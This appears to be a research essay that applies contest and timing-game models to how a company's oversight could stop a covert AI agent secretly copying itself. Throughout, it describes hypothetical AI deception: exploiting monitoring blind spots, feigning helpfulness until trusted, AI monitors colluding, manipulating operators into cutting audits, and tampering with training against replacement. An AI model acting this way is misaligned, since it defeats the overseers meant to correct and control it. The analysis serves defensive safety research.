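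The AI's knowledge of the checks can matter more than their coverage. Suppose the company's 100 units cover 45 of its 50 places evenly, leaving five blind spots. If the AI picks a place at random, the defender's overall chance of catching it is about 16%, almost the same as with full coverage. That chance falls to zero if the AI knows where the blind spots are and picks one.

An AI that finds a blind spot also has a reason to wait before exploiting it. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) models the choice facing a government that has, say, cracked an enemy's code. Acting on the decoded messages risks revealing that it can read them, so the government must decide whether to use the advantage now or save it for something more important. If a covert AI reasons similarly, standing oversight will look effective as long as little is at stake, and anyone judging it by its record will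 overestimate how well it would do against a takeover attempt.

In the extreme case, a covert AI does nothing for defenders to detect. In a 2022 essay, Karnofsky compared AIs to a population that avoids isolated, doomed revolts and waits for a chance to win together. In 2025 he suggested that an AI's best strategy might be to only be helpful, because people would then put it in charge of more and more. A server agent that followed this strategy would maintain the servers well and copy nothing, and after a few years the company might ask it to run the audits too. Researchers might find hints of deception inside the model, but Karnofsky doubts that these would convince many people if its behaviour had always been perfect.

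Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, objected that the company might replace the model before its opportunity came, and that later models might not share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this could give the AI a deadline. He thinks an AI in that position would try to make its successors more like itself, so people should pay most attention to its chances to tamper with training.

Good advice about where to look partly solves the dilution problem. If the company puts 20 of its 100 units into the training systems, its chance there against an AI with 10 units is 67%, while its chance in each of the other 49 places falls only from 17% to 14%. This is worthwhile if Karnofsky is right about the target.

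Karnofsky expects some AIs to act too early and cause trouble that warns people. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and expect organisations to trust an AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in lesser ones. But Karnofsky's patient AI would pass every such trial. Random checks would not expose it either, although they would make it less sure of the blind spots in oversight once it began to act. Against an AI that is only waiting, the optimists have to rely on examining the model itself, or on replacing it so often that it gains nothing by waiting.

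### When AI systems do the overseeing

AI agents already produce more records than people can read, and at Anthropic other AI models do most of the reading. Christiano anticipated a problem with this arrangement. He compared efforts to suppress influence-seeking AI to an immune system, and argued that they work only while the overseers understand more than the AI does. Once AI systems can outthink people, he argued, the overseers must also be AI, and the pressures that made the original AI seek influence act on them too.

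In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano added that the world may become hard for people to follow, because AI systems will be fast, numerous and expert in their own domains. People who deploy an AI system today often have to understand the work it will do, but Christiano expects them to automate much of that understanding too.

An overseer that changes sides does more damage than one that stops working. Suppose defenders have recognised a threat and brought 100 units to the right place against the AI's 10, and 80 of the defenders' units come from other AI systems. Their chance of winning is 91%. It drops to 67% if the 80 units fail, and to 18% if they join the other side. Relying on AI overseers can therefore weaken both standing oversight and a mobilised response. Christiano imagined military leaders who find that their automated forces ignore an order, and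 then that their emergency response fails for the same reason.

Handing the work back to people isn't simple. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) criticises the common belief that a human in the loop is enough to control an AI agent. People can oversee an agent only if its builders have deliberately given them usable tools for it. A company that had left its audits to AI for several years might no longer have those tools or anyone who knew how to use them.

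It is much less clear that AI overseers would side with the AI they are watching. In his 2022 essay, Karnofsky assumes cooperation among AIs without defending the assumption. In 2025 he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from difficulty coordinating, for instance between AIs at different companies. He also thought responsible companies could use their own AIs to detect and counter hostile ones.

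A defender can make collusion and shared errors less likely by choosing overseers that differ from the systems they watch, including simpler models the defender has more reason to trust. If two monitors each miss 20% of hostile actions, both miss the same action 4% of the time when their errors are independent, but up to 20% of the time when they have the same weaknesses. Two companies with equal monitoring budgets could therefore have very different values of b.

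### Oversight that shrinks by legitimate means

An AI that can persuade people to cut oversight doesn't have to evade it. Christiano expected influence-seeking systems to begin by making money for their owners and giving policy advice that seemed reasonable, and he thought they might eventually displace human control while acting legally. If the company asks its server agent how to save money, the agent can truthfully reply that the monthly audit has found nothing in three years, without mentioning that the auditor never samples backup traffic.

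Karnofsky described a more political route in 2025. AIs that had befriended many people could complain that they have no privacy or property, and build a movement that would take their side whenever someone tried to restrain them. Such a movement would likely oppose constant monitoring.

Support for oversight can decline without any AI's involvement. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has an interest in the subject, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions instead. That shift came from ordinary politics, but an AI that wanted less oversight could encourage a similar one, and people would struggle to distinguish its influence from everyone else's.

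If the company reduces its 100 units of effort by 10% a year, it has 59 left after five years, and its chance of winning in the place the AI chooses falls from 17% to 11%. If new uses for AI also double the number of places, the chance falls below 6%. In standard contest models each side chooses its own effort, but here the AI spends some of its effort y on reducing the defender's effort x, so a modeller who measures b once and holds it fixed will miss the decline.

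Narayanan and Kapoor predict the opposite trend. They think badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using, so companies will pay for control out of self-interest, and regulation will add to it. This is a good reason to expect companies to keep paying for checks on errors that customers notice, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep looking for a covert AI, which would try to avoid such errors.

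There is also little evidence that AI systems are eroding oversight in this way. Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology's interview that a gradual loss of human oversight is already happening. Her examples from research settings are models that deceive evaluators, change code to avoid shutdown, or manipulate operators to achieve other goals. Manipulating an operator comes closest to talking a company out of its audits, but manipulation isn't a legitimate means.

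Budget cuts and policy changes are also easier to see than a hidden operation, so employees, rivals and legislators have a chance to resist them. Christiano doubted they would resist in time. He thought people really would get richer for a while, and that even well-informed observers could disagree in good faith about whether anything had gone wrong.

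## How to put baseline defence into a contest formula

Optimists and sceptics can both accept that baseline defence, b, is above zero. They disagree about how large it is, whether it grows with a company's budget, and whether it mainly stops a covert AI directly or alerts people who can. There are four simple ways to replace the zero in the ratio form, and each requires the modeller to take a position on these questions.

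| Representation | AI's chance of winning | What the modeller assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | y / (y + b + x) | Routine work supplies a fixed effort b, and the defender adds x on suspicion |
| Discount | y / (y + fS) | A fraction f of total security spending S works against the AI |
| Suspicion | 1 / (1 + q), if both sides choose their best effort | The defender buys effort according to the probability q that a hostile AI exists |
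| Two stages | (1 - d)A0 + dA1 | Routine work has a chance d of setting off a mobilised response |

All the numbers below are illustrations, and m is 1 unless stated otherwise. A modeller can't just look up better values. In their survey *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) wrote that they knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions, although economists have long estimated production functions.

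### A floor under the defender's effort

The smallest change to the ratio form is to add b to the defender's side:

AI's chance of winning = y / (y + b + x)

Here x is the effort the defender adds when it suspects an attack, so x is zero for the company with the disloyal server agent. The table shows the agent's chance of success in that case.

| AI's effort | No floor | b = 1 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
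| 0.1 | 100% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 100% | 91% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 91% |

A floor of 1 removes the certain loss to a trivial effort, but it gives little protection against a serious one.

Contest theorists call an amount like b a head start. *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2016) gives the example of the University of Michigan, which once added 20 points out of 150 to the scores of minority applicants. *Investment in the Absence of Property Rights* (Konrad, 2002) gives a head start to a ruler whom rivals want to overthrow.

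In a model of AI takeover, only the defender should have a head start. Amegashie (2006), in *A contest success function with a tractable noise parameter*, adds the same constant to every contestant's effort in Tullock's formula, so that anyone can win by luck. If the constant is 1, an AI that does nothing has a 20% chance of taking over from a defender who commits 3 units. Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Parametric Contest Success Functions*, allow the constants to differ and interpret each side's chance when nobody invests anything as its prior chance of winning. If only the defender has the floor b, the AI's prior chance is zero, which avoids the odd result of the difference form, where an AI that makes no attempt has an even chance.

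The floor also lets a company that exerts no effort still affect the contest, unlike a company that is absent. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, identifies the assumption that rules out head starts. Under this assumption, which he calls dummy consistency, removing a contestant who exerts no effort leaves everyone else's chances unchanged. The ratio form satisfies this condition, so a modeller who uses it and enters zero for the company assumes that the agent would do equally well if the company, with its permissions and logs, did not exist.

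A head start makes the choice of units important. In the plain ratio form, doubling all the efforts leaves each contestant's chance of winning unchanged. In an example of Yu's, three contestants with efforts of 2, 1 and 0 each have a head start of 1, and doubling the efforts raises the leader's chance from 1/2 to 5/9. A b of 1 is therefore meaningful only once the modeller has defined a unit of the AI's effort. A fixed floor also gives less protection as the AI's effort grows. If the agent can run ten times as many copies of itself and its effort rises from 1 to 10, its chance against a floor of 1 rises from 50% to 91%.

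Head starts have less theoretical support than the plain ratio form. Yu reports that they have been criticised as ad hoc, because economists have largely failed to derive them from a contest in which performance is partly luck. He derives them from axioms, general conditions that a formula should satisfy, but his derivation requires at least three contestants, and he gives a counterexample for two. In a contest between one defender and one AI, adding b therefore remains a judgement about what routine security does.

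#### Draws

The floor is easier to justify as a kind of draw. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a formula that allows for neither side winning, which Blavatskyy (2010) derived from axioms in *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw*. In its simplest version, the AI wins with chance y / (1 + x + y), the defender wins with chance x / (1 + x + y), and the chance of a draw is 1 / (1 + x + y). Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest thinking of Nature as a third party with a fixed stock of weapons, and of a draw as a win for Nature.

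The AI's chance of winning in this formula is the same as with a floor of 1, but its failures have different consequences. If the agent commits one unit and the company adds nothing, the company wins half the time in the floor model, whereas in the draw model the company never wins and half the contests end in a draw. For example, if a server crashes during the nightly copying and ruins the copy, the result is a draw because the agent is still in place the next night.

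Yu shows that a head start works like the possibility of a draw, with the prize then going to the contestants in proportion to their head starts. If only the defender has a head start, the defender gets the prize in every draw. This is reasonable if the question is whether an AI will have taken over by a certain date, but too generous to the defender if the question is whether the company has dealt with the agent.

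#### How the two sides respond to a floor

An AI that knows about the floor would choose its effort to suit. Let V be the value it places on winning, in the same units as effort. With x at zero, it maximises Vy / (y + b) - y. An extra unit of effort is worth Vb / (y + b)² to the AI and costs 1, so it does best to stop where the two are equal:

y = √(Vb) - b

AI's chance of winning = 1 - √(b/V)

With a prize V of 100 and a baseline defence b of 1, the AI commits 9 units and wins 90% of the time. With b at 25, it commits 25 and wins half the time. It commits nothing if b is 100 or more, so baseline defence deters the AI completely only when it is at least as large as the prize. If V is 10,000, a baseline of 1 leaves the AI with a 99% chance of winning. But even a small baseline makes the AI commit far more than the trivial effort needed to beat a defender who exerts none.

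Konrad models a contest without luck, in which the incumbent's head start is added to its effort and the side with the higher total wins. A rival who commits less than the head start always loses, even if the incumbent does nothing. Neither side exerts any effort if the prize is worth no more than the head start, but both randomize their effort if it is worth more. Suppose the head start is 10, the prize is 40, and the two sides' efforts are equally effective. The rival stays out a quarter of the time and otherwise commits between 10 and 40 units. If the prize is 1,000 instead, the rival stays out only 1% of the time.

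A permission resembles Konrad's head start, because it stops every attempt too weak to get around it and no others. A company that relies mostly on permissions could therefore be completely safe from today's agents and defenceless against slightly more capable ones. A random audit is closer to the ratio form with a floor, because it has some chance of catching an attempt of any size.

These calculations assume that the AI knows how large the head start is. Seel (2013), in *The Value of Information in Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions*, studies a contest in which one player is unsure of the rival's head start. The stronger player benefits from this uncertainty only for certain distributions of the head start, so a company shouldn't assume that secrecy about its controls will help.

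Once the company suspects the agent, the floor matters much less. Franke and colleagues found that favoured players in ratio-type contests use a head start in place of effort. Suppose both sides value winning at 100, know about each other and choose their effort optimally. Without a floor, each commits 25 units. With a floor of 1, the company adds 24, and with a floor of 20 it adds 5. Its chance of winning is 50% in each case, so the floor saves the company effort without making it safer. Franke and colleagues cite a similar result by Dasgupta and Nti, who found that when identical players get identical head starts, an organiser who wants as much effort as possible should set them to zero. An unsuspecting company has no effort to cut back, so all of b adds to its protection.

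### A discount on total spending

A company that doubles its security budget presumably gets more baseline defence, which a constant b doesn't reflect. A modeller can instead make b a fraction f of total security spending S:

AI's chance of winning = y / (y + fS)

If the company spends 100 units and the agent commits 10, the agent's chance of winning is 9% when all the company's spending counts, 50% when a tenth of it counts and 91% when a hundredth does. In the earlier example, the budget is spread evenly over fifty places, so f, the fraction that counts, is 1/50.

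Rai and Sarin distinguish between a contestant's actual investment and its effective investment, and only the latter affects the chances. Each contestant has its own technology for converting actual investment into effective investment, which also depends on its inherent characteristics. The simplest such technology is a constant f. But f probably falls as the budget grows, because a company can set its most useful permissions cheaply, while the hundredth analyst mostly reads more of the same logs. A modeller who measured f at a small company and applied it to a large one would therefore overestimate b.

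Garfinkel and Skaperdas say that a defender typically has the advantage, which they represent by giving the defender's effort more than half of the total weight. A discount gives it less than half. For example, an f of 0.1 is equivalent to a weight of 1/11 for the defender and 10/11 for the AI. The usual advantage presumably belongs to a defender who expects an attack, and an unsuspecting company doesn't expect one.

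With the budget fixed at 100, a discount of 0.01 and a floor of 1 give identical results, but at any other budget they differ. In *Favoritism in Contests*, Kirkegaard (2008) compares a head start, which adds a bonus to a contestant's score, with a handicap, which reduces the score by a fixed percentage, and finds that a handicap doesn't cancel out a head start. Suppose only a tenth of a company's spending counts. If it spends 100 units, a bonus of 90 would bring its effective effort back up to 100. But if it then doubled its spending, its effective effort would rise only to 110, rather than to 200. A modeller could reasonably use a floor for permissions and a discount for monitoring and staff.

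#### What could measure the fraction

Coverage, the share of AI agents' activity that a company's monitors and auditors examine, is the easiest measure to obtain. An average could be misleading, because a covert AI would not spread its actions evenly across activities with different coverage. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's monitors read all of one kind of internal activity and 0.2% of another. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a monitor would recognise a hostile action it read.

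Planted tests would measure results more directly. A company could ask a team to run hidden operations of known size through its systems, without telling the people on duty, and count how many routine oversight stops. If it stops a share p of operations of size y, then

b = y × p / (1 - p)

Suppose a company's standing oversight stops 20% of operations of size 10. Then the baseline defence, b, is 2.5 units, and its share of a budget of 100, f, is 2.5%. The company could repeat the operations with staff who know that one is under way. If they stop 80%, their effort is 40 units, so knowing about the threat increases the same organisation's effective effort sixteenfold.

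These estimates depend on m, which the company cannot determine from one test. The same 20% would imply a b of about 0.6 if m is 0.5, and about 6.3 if m is 3. The company could estimate m by also running operations four times as large. Routine oversight would stop 11% of those if m is 0.5, 6% if m is 1, and 0.4% if m is 3.

Planted tests probably overestimate f, because testers use only the routes they have thought of, and f is zero in a blind spot.

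### Effort chosen under suspicion

Floors and discounts take the defender's spending as given. A modeller can also derive it from what the defender believes. Suppose the company is deciding how much to spend specifically on stopping a hostile AI, and its suspicion that one is at work is q. It pays for its effort whether or not the AI exists, but benefits only if it does. If V is the value of winning to both sides, the company maximises

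qVx / (x + y) - x

A hostile AI knows that it exists, so it maximises

Vy / (x + y) - y

The company should add effort until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs, which happens when qVy / (x + y)² = 1. The same reasoning for the AI gives Vx / (x + y)² = 1. The two left-hand sides are therefore equal, so x = qy. Putting qy in place of x in the AI's condition gives

y = qV / (1 + q)²

x = q²V / (1 + q)²

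Defender's chance of winning = x / (x + y) = q / (1 + q)

The table shows the results when V is 100. The last column assumes that a hostile AI does exist.

| Suspicion q | Defender's effort | AI's effort | Defender's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 8.3 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.98 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

In this model, the defender always exerts some effort as long as q is above zero, but when q is small that effort is tiny and makes almost no difference to the outcome. Cutting a small q to a tenth reduces the AI's effort to about a tenth and the defender's to about a hundredth. If the company is right that there is a 1% chance of a hostile AI, its optimal effort lowers the overall chance of a takeover from 1% to 0.99%.

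This result depends heavily on the stakes being equal. If winning is worth r times as much to the defender as to the AI, the defender's chance of winning becomes qr / (1 + qr). With r at 100, a suspicion of 1% is enough for an even chance. Humanity might well have that much more at stake than an AI. But a company setting its security budget counts mainly its own losses, so its r could be far lower.

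#### When the best effort is exactly zero

The defender's effort stays above zero only because the AI relaxes as suspicion falls. Suppose the AI's effort is fixed instead, perhaps because copying itself takes a certain amount of work however little resistance it expects. At x = 0, extra defensive effort is worth qV/y per unit and costs 1. The best effort is therefore zero whenever qV is no more than y. Above that threshold it is

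x = √(qVy) - y

If V is 100 and y is 2, the threshold is a suspicion of 2%. The two clues in the earlier example raised the auditor's suspicion from 0.1% to about 2.4% and then to about 38%. Before either clue, the company's best effort is zero and it is certain to lose. After the first clue, its best effort is 0.19 units, which gives it a 9% chance of winning. After the second, its best effort is 6.7 units, which gives it a 77% chance.

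The suspicion model doesn't count the routine security that the company bought to stop thieves and software faults. A modeller can include it by adding a floor, b, to the company's effort. With b at 1, the company has a 33% chance before it suspects anything, but the threshold for adding effort rises from 2% to 4.5% because the first extra unit now achieves less. The company therefore adds nothing after the first clue. This is a mild version of the worry that routine controls delay a mobilised response, but the delay does no harm here because a 33% chance is better than the 9% the company would have had without the floor. After the second clue, the company adds 5.7 units and has the same 77% chance as it would without the floor.

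#### Contests with an uncertain number of rivals

Economists have studied contestants who do not know how many rivals they face. *Population uncertainty in contests* (Myerson and Wärneryd, 2006) shows that if at least one participant is certain to appear, contestants spend less in total than they would if the number were known and equal to the average. *Contests with a stochastic number of players* shows that total spending rises with the probability that each potential player takes part. Both results are consistent with low suspicion leading to low effort.

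Münster (2006), in *Contests with an unknown number of contestants*, found an effect in the other direction. When only a small fraction of potential contestants is likely to be active, adding potential contestants makes each active one spend more. With full information, adding contestants makes each spend less. By this reasoning, a company that goes from ten AI agents to a thousand should increase its effort, even if each agent is still just as unlikely to be hostile.

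In models like these, everyone is equally uncertain. Suppose two players value winning at 100 and each thinks the other has a 10% chance of taking part. Each does best to commit 2.5 units, a tenth of what they would commit if both were certain to appear. When both appear, each still wins half the time. In the suspicion model, a defender with a q of 10% wins only 9% of the time, because the AI does not share the defender's doubt.

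*Effort levels in a Cournot Nash contest with asymmetric information* studies a contest in which one player does not know how much the opponent values the prize. The uninformed player exerts less effort as the risk grows, and wins less often on average. An AI that may not exist is an extreme case, equivalent to an opponent who values the prize at V with probability q and at zero otherwise. In *Activity and inactivity in a rent-seeking contest with private information*, Schoonbeek and Winkel (2006) work out when the informed player, whose valuation is either high or low, exerts no effort. An AI that cares only a little about power could be the side that exerts no effort.

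### Two stages, with an alarm between them

Logs, alerts and audits work mainly by prompting people to act, which a two-stage model represents directly:

Takeover chance = (1 - d)A0 + dA1

Here d is the chance that standing oversight triggers a mobilised response in time, A0 is the AI's chance of success without that response, and A1 is its chance with it. If d is 30%, A0 is 80% and A1 is 10%, the AI has a 59% chance of takeover. Raising d to 60% lowers that to 38%.

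We can calculate A0 and A1 from the floor model. Suppose the agent commits 4 units, the floor is 1, and a mobilised response adds 35. The agent's chance of success is 4/5, or 80%, without the response and 4/40, or 10%, with it. This lets us separate the two effects of standing oversight.

| What standing oversight does | b | d | Takeover chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Obstructs the AI | 1 | 0 | 80% |
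| Raises the alarm | 0 | 30% | 73% |
| Both | 1 | 30% | 59% |

A modeller might enter zero for the company because none of its routine controls would stop the agent. Zero could be the correct value for b and still lead to a forecast of 100% when the right figure is 73%. Access controls mostly affect b, and logs and audits mostly affect d, so how a company divides its spending between them matters as well as the total.

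#### What d is made of

For oversight to trigger a timely response, someone or something has to notice the AI's activity, people have to recognise it as a threat, and they have to act before it is too late. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 50% and 75%, d is 30%. Monitoring that noticed everything would raise d only to 37.5% and lower the takeover chance from 59% to 54%. If people instead recognised every threat that the existing monitoring noticed, d would be 60% and the takeover chance 38%. A company with these numbers would gain more from training its auditors than from adding monitors. In this model, the sceptics' argument that warnings look like faults is an argument that the chance of recognising a threat is low.

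A formula that Skaperdas and Vaidya use for lawsuits and lobbying could help a modeller estimate that number. Each side produces evidence, and the chance that a decision-maker accepts its case depends on the evidence, on how much easier the truth is to prove, and on the decision-maker's initial leaning. Suppose an analyst tells a manager that the server agent is hostile, while the agent has arranged its records to suggest an innocent mistake. If the manager leans 99 to 1 towards the innocent explanation, and the truth is no easier to prove than a falsehood, the analyst needs 99 times as much evidence as the agent for an even chance of being believed. If the truth is nine times as easy to prove, the analyst needs only 11 times as much.

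#### Where preparation helps

Companies can also prepare the response itself. Münster's *Contests with investment* models players who first invest in lowering their costs of fighting and then fight. A company that has rehearsed disconnecting its agents, and can run its servers without them for a week, has made this kind of investment, which would lower A1. The value of that investment depends on d. With d at 30%, lowering A1 from 10% to zero reduces the takeover chance by 3 percentage points, while lowering A0 from 80% to 70% reduces it by 7. With d at 90%, the first change reduces it by 9 points and the second by 1.

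Some models leave no room for either improvement. For simplicity, *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* assumes that an AI that confronts humans always succeeds. In the two-stage model, this sets both A0 and A1 to 100%, which makes d irrelevant. Defence can then influence the AI only by lowering the AI's payoff from confrontation. A modeller who borrows this assumption for a forecast assumes, without examining the question, that baseline defence cannot change the AI's chance of success.

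#### An AI that holds back

So far d has not depended on what the AI does, but a larger operation is usually easier to notice. Suppose d is y / (y + 10), with the floor still at 1 and the mobilised response still at 35.

| AI's effort | d | A0 | A1 | Takeover chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 3% | 46% |
| 4 | 29% | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| 20 | 67% | 95% | 36% | 56% |
| 100 | 91% | 99% | 74% | 76% |

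An AI with 20 units does better to use only 4, because using all 20 makes a mobilised response much more likely. An AI with 100 units can risk being noticed, since it would probably win anyway. Under these assumptions, standing oversight limits an AI of moderate strength to a 60% chance of winning, even though the AI could easily overwhelm the oversight itself. This benefit disappears once the AI can also beat the mobilised response.

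The model treats the operation as a single event with one value of d. An AI that holds back would probably need more nights to finish, and the company's monitors and auditors would have another chance to notice it each night.

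## Models of repeated checks against a hidden opponent

The server agent needs at least 100 nights to finish its copying, and somebody might notice it on any of them. Let h be the detection rate, the chance per day that standing oversight notices a hidden operation. If each day's chance is independent of every other day's, then over T days

Chance of detection = 1 - (1 - h)^T

If h is 0.5%, standing oversight misses the agent on 199 days out of 200, but its chance of detecting the agent is 14% within a month, 39% within 100 days and 84% within a year. Oversight that is very unlikely to detect the agent on any one day can therefore be a strong defence against a slow operation.

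Copying more slowly doesn't necessarily help the agent. Suppose it copies 5 gigabytes a night instead of 10 and takes 200 nights. If that halves h, the chance of detection over the whole operation is still 39%. If h stays the same, perhaps because defenders detect the agent by the odd address rather than the volume of traffic, the chance rises to 63%. The slower pace helps only if h falls by more than half. If h falls to a quarter of its original value, for example, the chance is 22%.

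### Misses that repeat

The formula multiplies the daily chances of missing the agent, which is correct only if a miss on one day doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. If there is a 30% chance that the whole operation lies in a blind spot, the chance of detection within a year falls from 84% to 59%, and it can't exceed 70% however long the checks continue.

Better checks elsewhere do little about this. Doubling h to 1% raises the one-year figure from 59% to 68%. Halving the chance of a blind spot instead raises it to 71%, which no increase in h could achieve.

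A year without a detection is also less reassuring than it seems. If a hidden operation exists and nobody has noticed it after a year, the chance that it lies in a blind spot has risen from 30% to 73%, and the chance of noticing it the next day has fallen from 0.35% to about 0.14%.

The same thing happens, less severely, when some operations are merely harder to notice than others. Suppose h is 0.9% for half of all operations and 0.1% for the other half. The average h is still 0.5%, but the average chance of detection within a year is 63% instead of 84%. Using only the average h will therefore overestimate the chance that a long series of checks detects an operation.

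Periodic audits follow the same arithmetic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who examines 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of recognising a fault in any control examined. One audit finds a particular fault 32% of the time, and three annual audits find it 69% of the time. The 69% figure assumes the auditor draws a fresh sample each year. An auditor who examined the same eight controls every time would have only a 40% chance of finding the fault in three years, and further audits would barely raise it.

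Different kinds of checks can also share weaknesses, as the two monitors do. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten safeguards which each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one of ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and in 10% of cases if they were perfectly correlated. They compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven ways such techniques can fail, and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share weaknesses. However, they cover only training and design methods and leave out monitoring, which they consider promising partly because it works so differently.

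More direct evidence comes from AI systems that check each other's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and a majority vote among five of them gave less than half the expected gain in reliability. Other research it cites found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that an AI judge favours models that resemble it. Writing a program is a different task from spotting a covert AI, but a company that replaces its monitor with a newer model every year may be getting a less independent check than it thinks.

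Optimists and sceptics could agree that h is 0.5% and still disagree about the chance of detection after a year, because that chance also depends on why checks miss. If misses are mostly bad luck, such as a tired auditor or a sample that left out the relevant night, they average out over many checks. But if the agent's disguise fools the company's monitor, it will probably fool the same monitor again. Random sampling and a change of auditors make misses more like bad luck, while an AI that learns where the checks are makes them more likely to recur. For such an AI, 30% is far too low an estimate of the chance that it works in a blind spot.

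### Taking control back without knowing who has it

Some routine security work removes intruders without detecting them. A company that changes its passwords and rebuilds its servers from clean copies every week evicts anyone relying on the old passwords or servers. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this kind of defence as a game, motivated by stealthy, long-running attacks on companies and governments.

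In FlipIt, a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, which carries a fixed penalty. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who held the resource only by making a move. Each player's score is the share of time it has control, minus its penalties for moving. The defender may therefore reset a resource it already controls, as a company does when it changes passwords that nobody has stolen.

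Suppose the company resets a server every 7 days and an attacker takes it over every 28 days, each starting at a random time. On average, a takeover comes halfway between resets, so the attacker controls the server for 3.5 days in every 28, or 12.5% of the time. Daily resets would reduce that to 1.8%. If the company reset the server every 28 days and the attacker took it over every 7, the attacker would have control 87.5% of the time.

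Fast resets can also make the attacker give up. If a takeover costs the attacker the equivalent of 4 days of control, and weekly resets give it only 3.5 days in return, it does better not to attack. In general, the defender deters this kind of attacker by resetting at intervals shorter than twice the attacker's cost, measured in days of control. But the defender has to be able to afford the resets. Weekly resets use up a seventh of the server's value if each costs the company the equivalent of one day of control, and all of it if each costs seven. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to make resets cheap, for example by running servers as virtual machines that they can rebuild from a clean copy.

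An attacker who learns the schedule is much harder to drive out. It can strike just after each weekly reset and keep control nearly all the time. Each attack then gains it 7 days of control, when 4 would be enough to justify the effort, so the company would have to reset more often than every 4 days to make it leave.

Random timing takes this advantage away. Suppose the company still resets once a week on average, but a reset is equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one was. The attacker then can't use the time of the last reset to predict the next. An attacker who strikes once a week has control 63% of the time instead of nearly always. Random resets are worse against the original attacker, who struck every 28 days without knowing the schedule. That attacker's share of time in control rises from 12.5% to about 25%, because some of the gaps between random resets are long.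 In van Dijk and colleagues' simulations against an attacker who learns the time of the last reset, the defender scored 15% to 140% higher by waiting a fixed time after each reset and then a random time.

Later versions of the game have several resources. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes a version in which the attacker may need to control all the resources at once or just one resource. If there are five resources and the attacker has an independent 12.5% chance of holding each at any moment, it holds all five 0.003% of the time and at least one 49% of the time.

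FlipIt assumes that a reset always returns control to the defender. This fits a covert AI badly, because the server agent is an insider. If the company rebuilds the server and reinstalls the same agent with the same permissions, the agent regains control. A reset would have to replace the agent with a model that does not share its aims, and even that would not affect a copy already running elsewhere. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders with their own preferences to the version of FlipIt with regular moves.

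### Checking before resetting

*Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) points out that FlipIt's defender also knows less than most real defenders, who have at least some information from logs and intrusion alarms. *PoolFlip* (2025) adds a third option to resetting and waiting by letting both players inspect a resource without taking it.

In *Are We Compromised?*, Pham and Cid worked out when inspection is worthwhile for a defender who checks at regular intervals and resets only after finding an intruder. Perfect checks give the defender exactly as much control as blind resets at the same intervals, so only the cost matters. Blind resets are never better if a check costs at most a quarter as much as a reset, and checks are never better if they cost at least as much as a reset. Between those limits, the better choice depends on how often the attacker strikes.

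In the next version of the model, checks can fail, and if one misses a takeover, later checks miss it too until the attacker next acts on the resource. If a check has an 80% chance of recognising a takeover, the defender is in control for 80% as much time as with perfect checks. Against our 28-day attacker, weekly checks keep the company in control 70% of the time, and daily checks 79%. More frequent checks can't raise this above 80%. Blind daily resets would keep the company in control 98% of the time, because a reset removes a takeover without having to recognise it.

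Pham and Cid also found that defenders have more reason to prefer blind resets when the attacker rarely touches the resource, because a missed takeover then stays missed for longer. This result applies well to a patient AI, so a company worried about one would do better to spend on regularly replacing models and passwords than on more frequent runs of a check the AI has already passed.

### Resets meant for somebody else

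Even a company that has never considered hostile AI resets passwords and rebuilds servers because of ordinary criminals. In *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags studied a defender who faces both untargeted and targeted attackers. Untargeted attackers, such as the senders of mass phishing emails, arrive at a steady average rate whatever the defender does. A targeted attacker watches the defender's resets and plans around them. Each targeted attack takes a random amount of time and fails if the defender makes a reset before the attack finishes.

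When the targeted attacker is the only threat, a defender who is good enough to keep it out has no stable plan. Once the attacker stays away, the defender saves money by stopping the resets, and the attacker comes back. Untargeted attacks can give the defender a reason to keep resetting, which can lead to a stable outcome where the defender resets on a regular schedule and the targeted attacker never attacks.

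In that outcome, the defender uses the same schedule they would choose if only the untargeted attackers existed. They don't need to suspect the targeted attacker, or even have imagined it. This is probably the best formal support for the optimists' argument that defences against people also obstruct machines.

Whether the routine works against a targeted attacker depends on how fast the attacker is. Suppose ordinary crime leads the company to reset every 7 days. An attacker whose attacks take 28 days on average can expect about 0.8 days of control between resets. If its attacks take 7 days on average, it can expect 2.6 days, and if they take one day, 6 days. If an attack is worthwhile only when it yields more than 3 days of control, weekly resets deter the first two attackers but not the third. As with permissions, a routine that stops today's AI agents could fail against better ones.

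Laszka and colleagues also concluded that regular resets are better than random ones, which contradicts FlipIt's lesson. In their model, the attacker's best plan is to start right after a reset, but it can't control when the attack will succeed, so knowing the schedule helps it little. Regular resets therefore work better against an opponent that needs an uncertain amount of time to break in, while random resets work better against one that can take control at will. The server agent looks more like the second kind because it already has its permissions.

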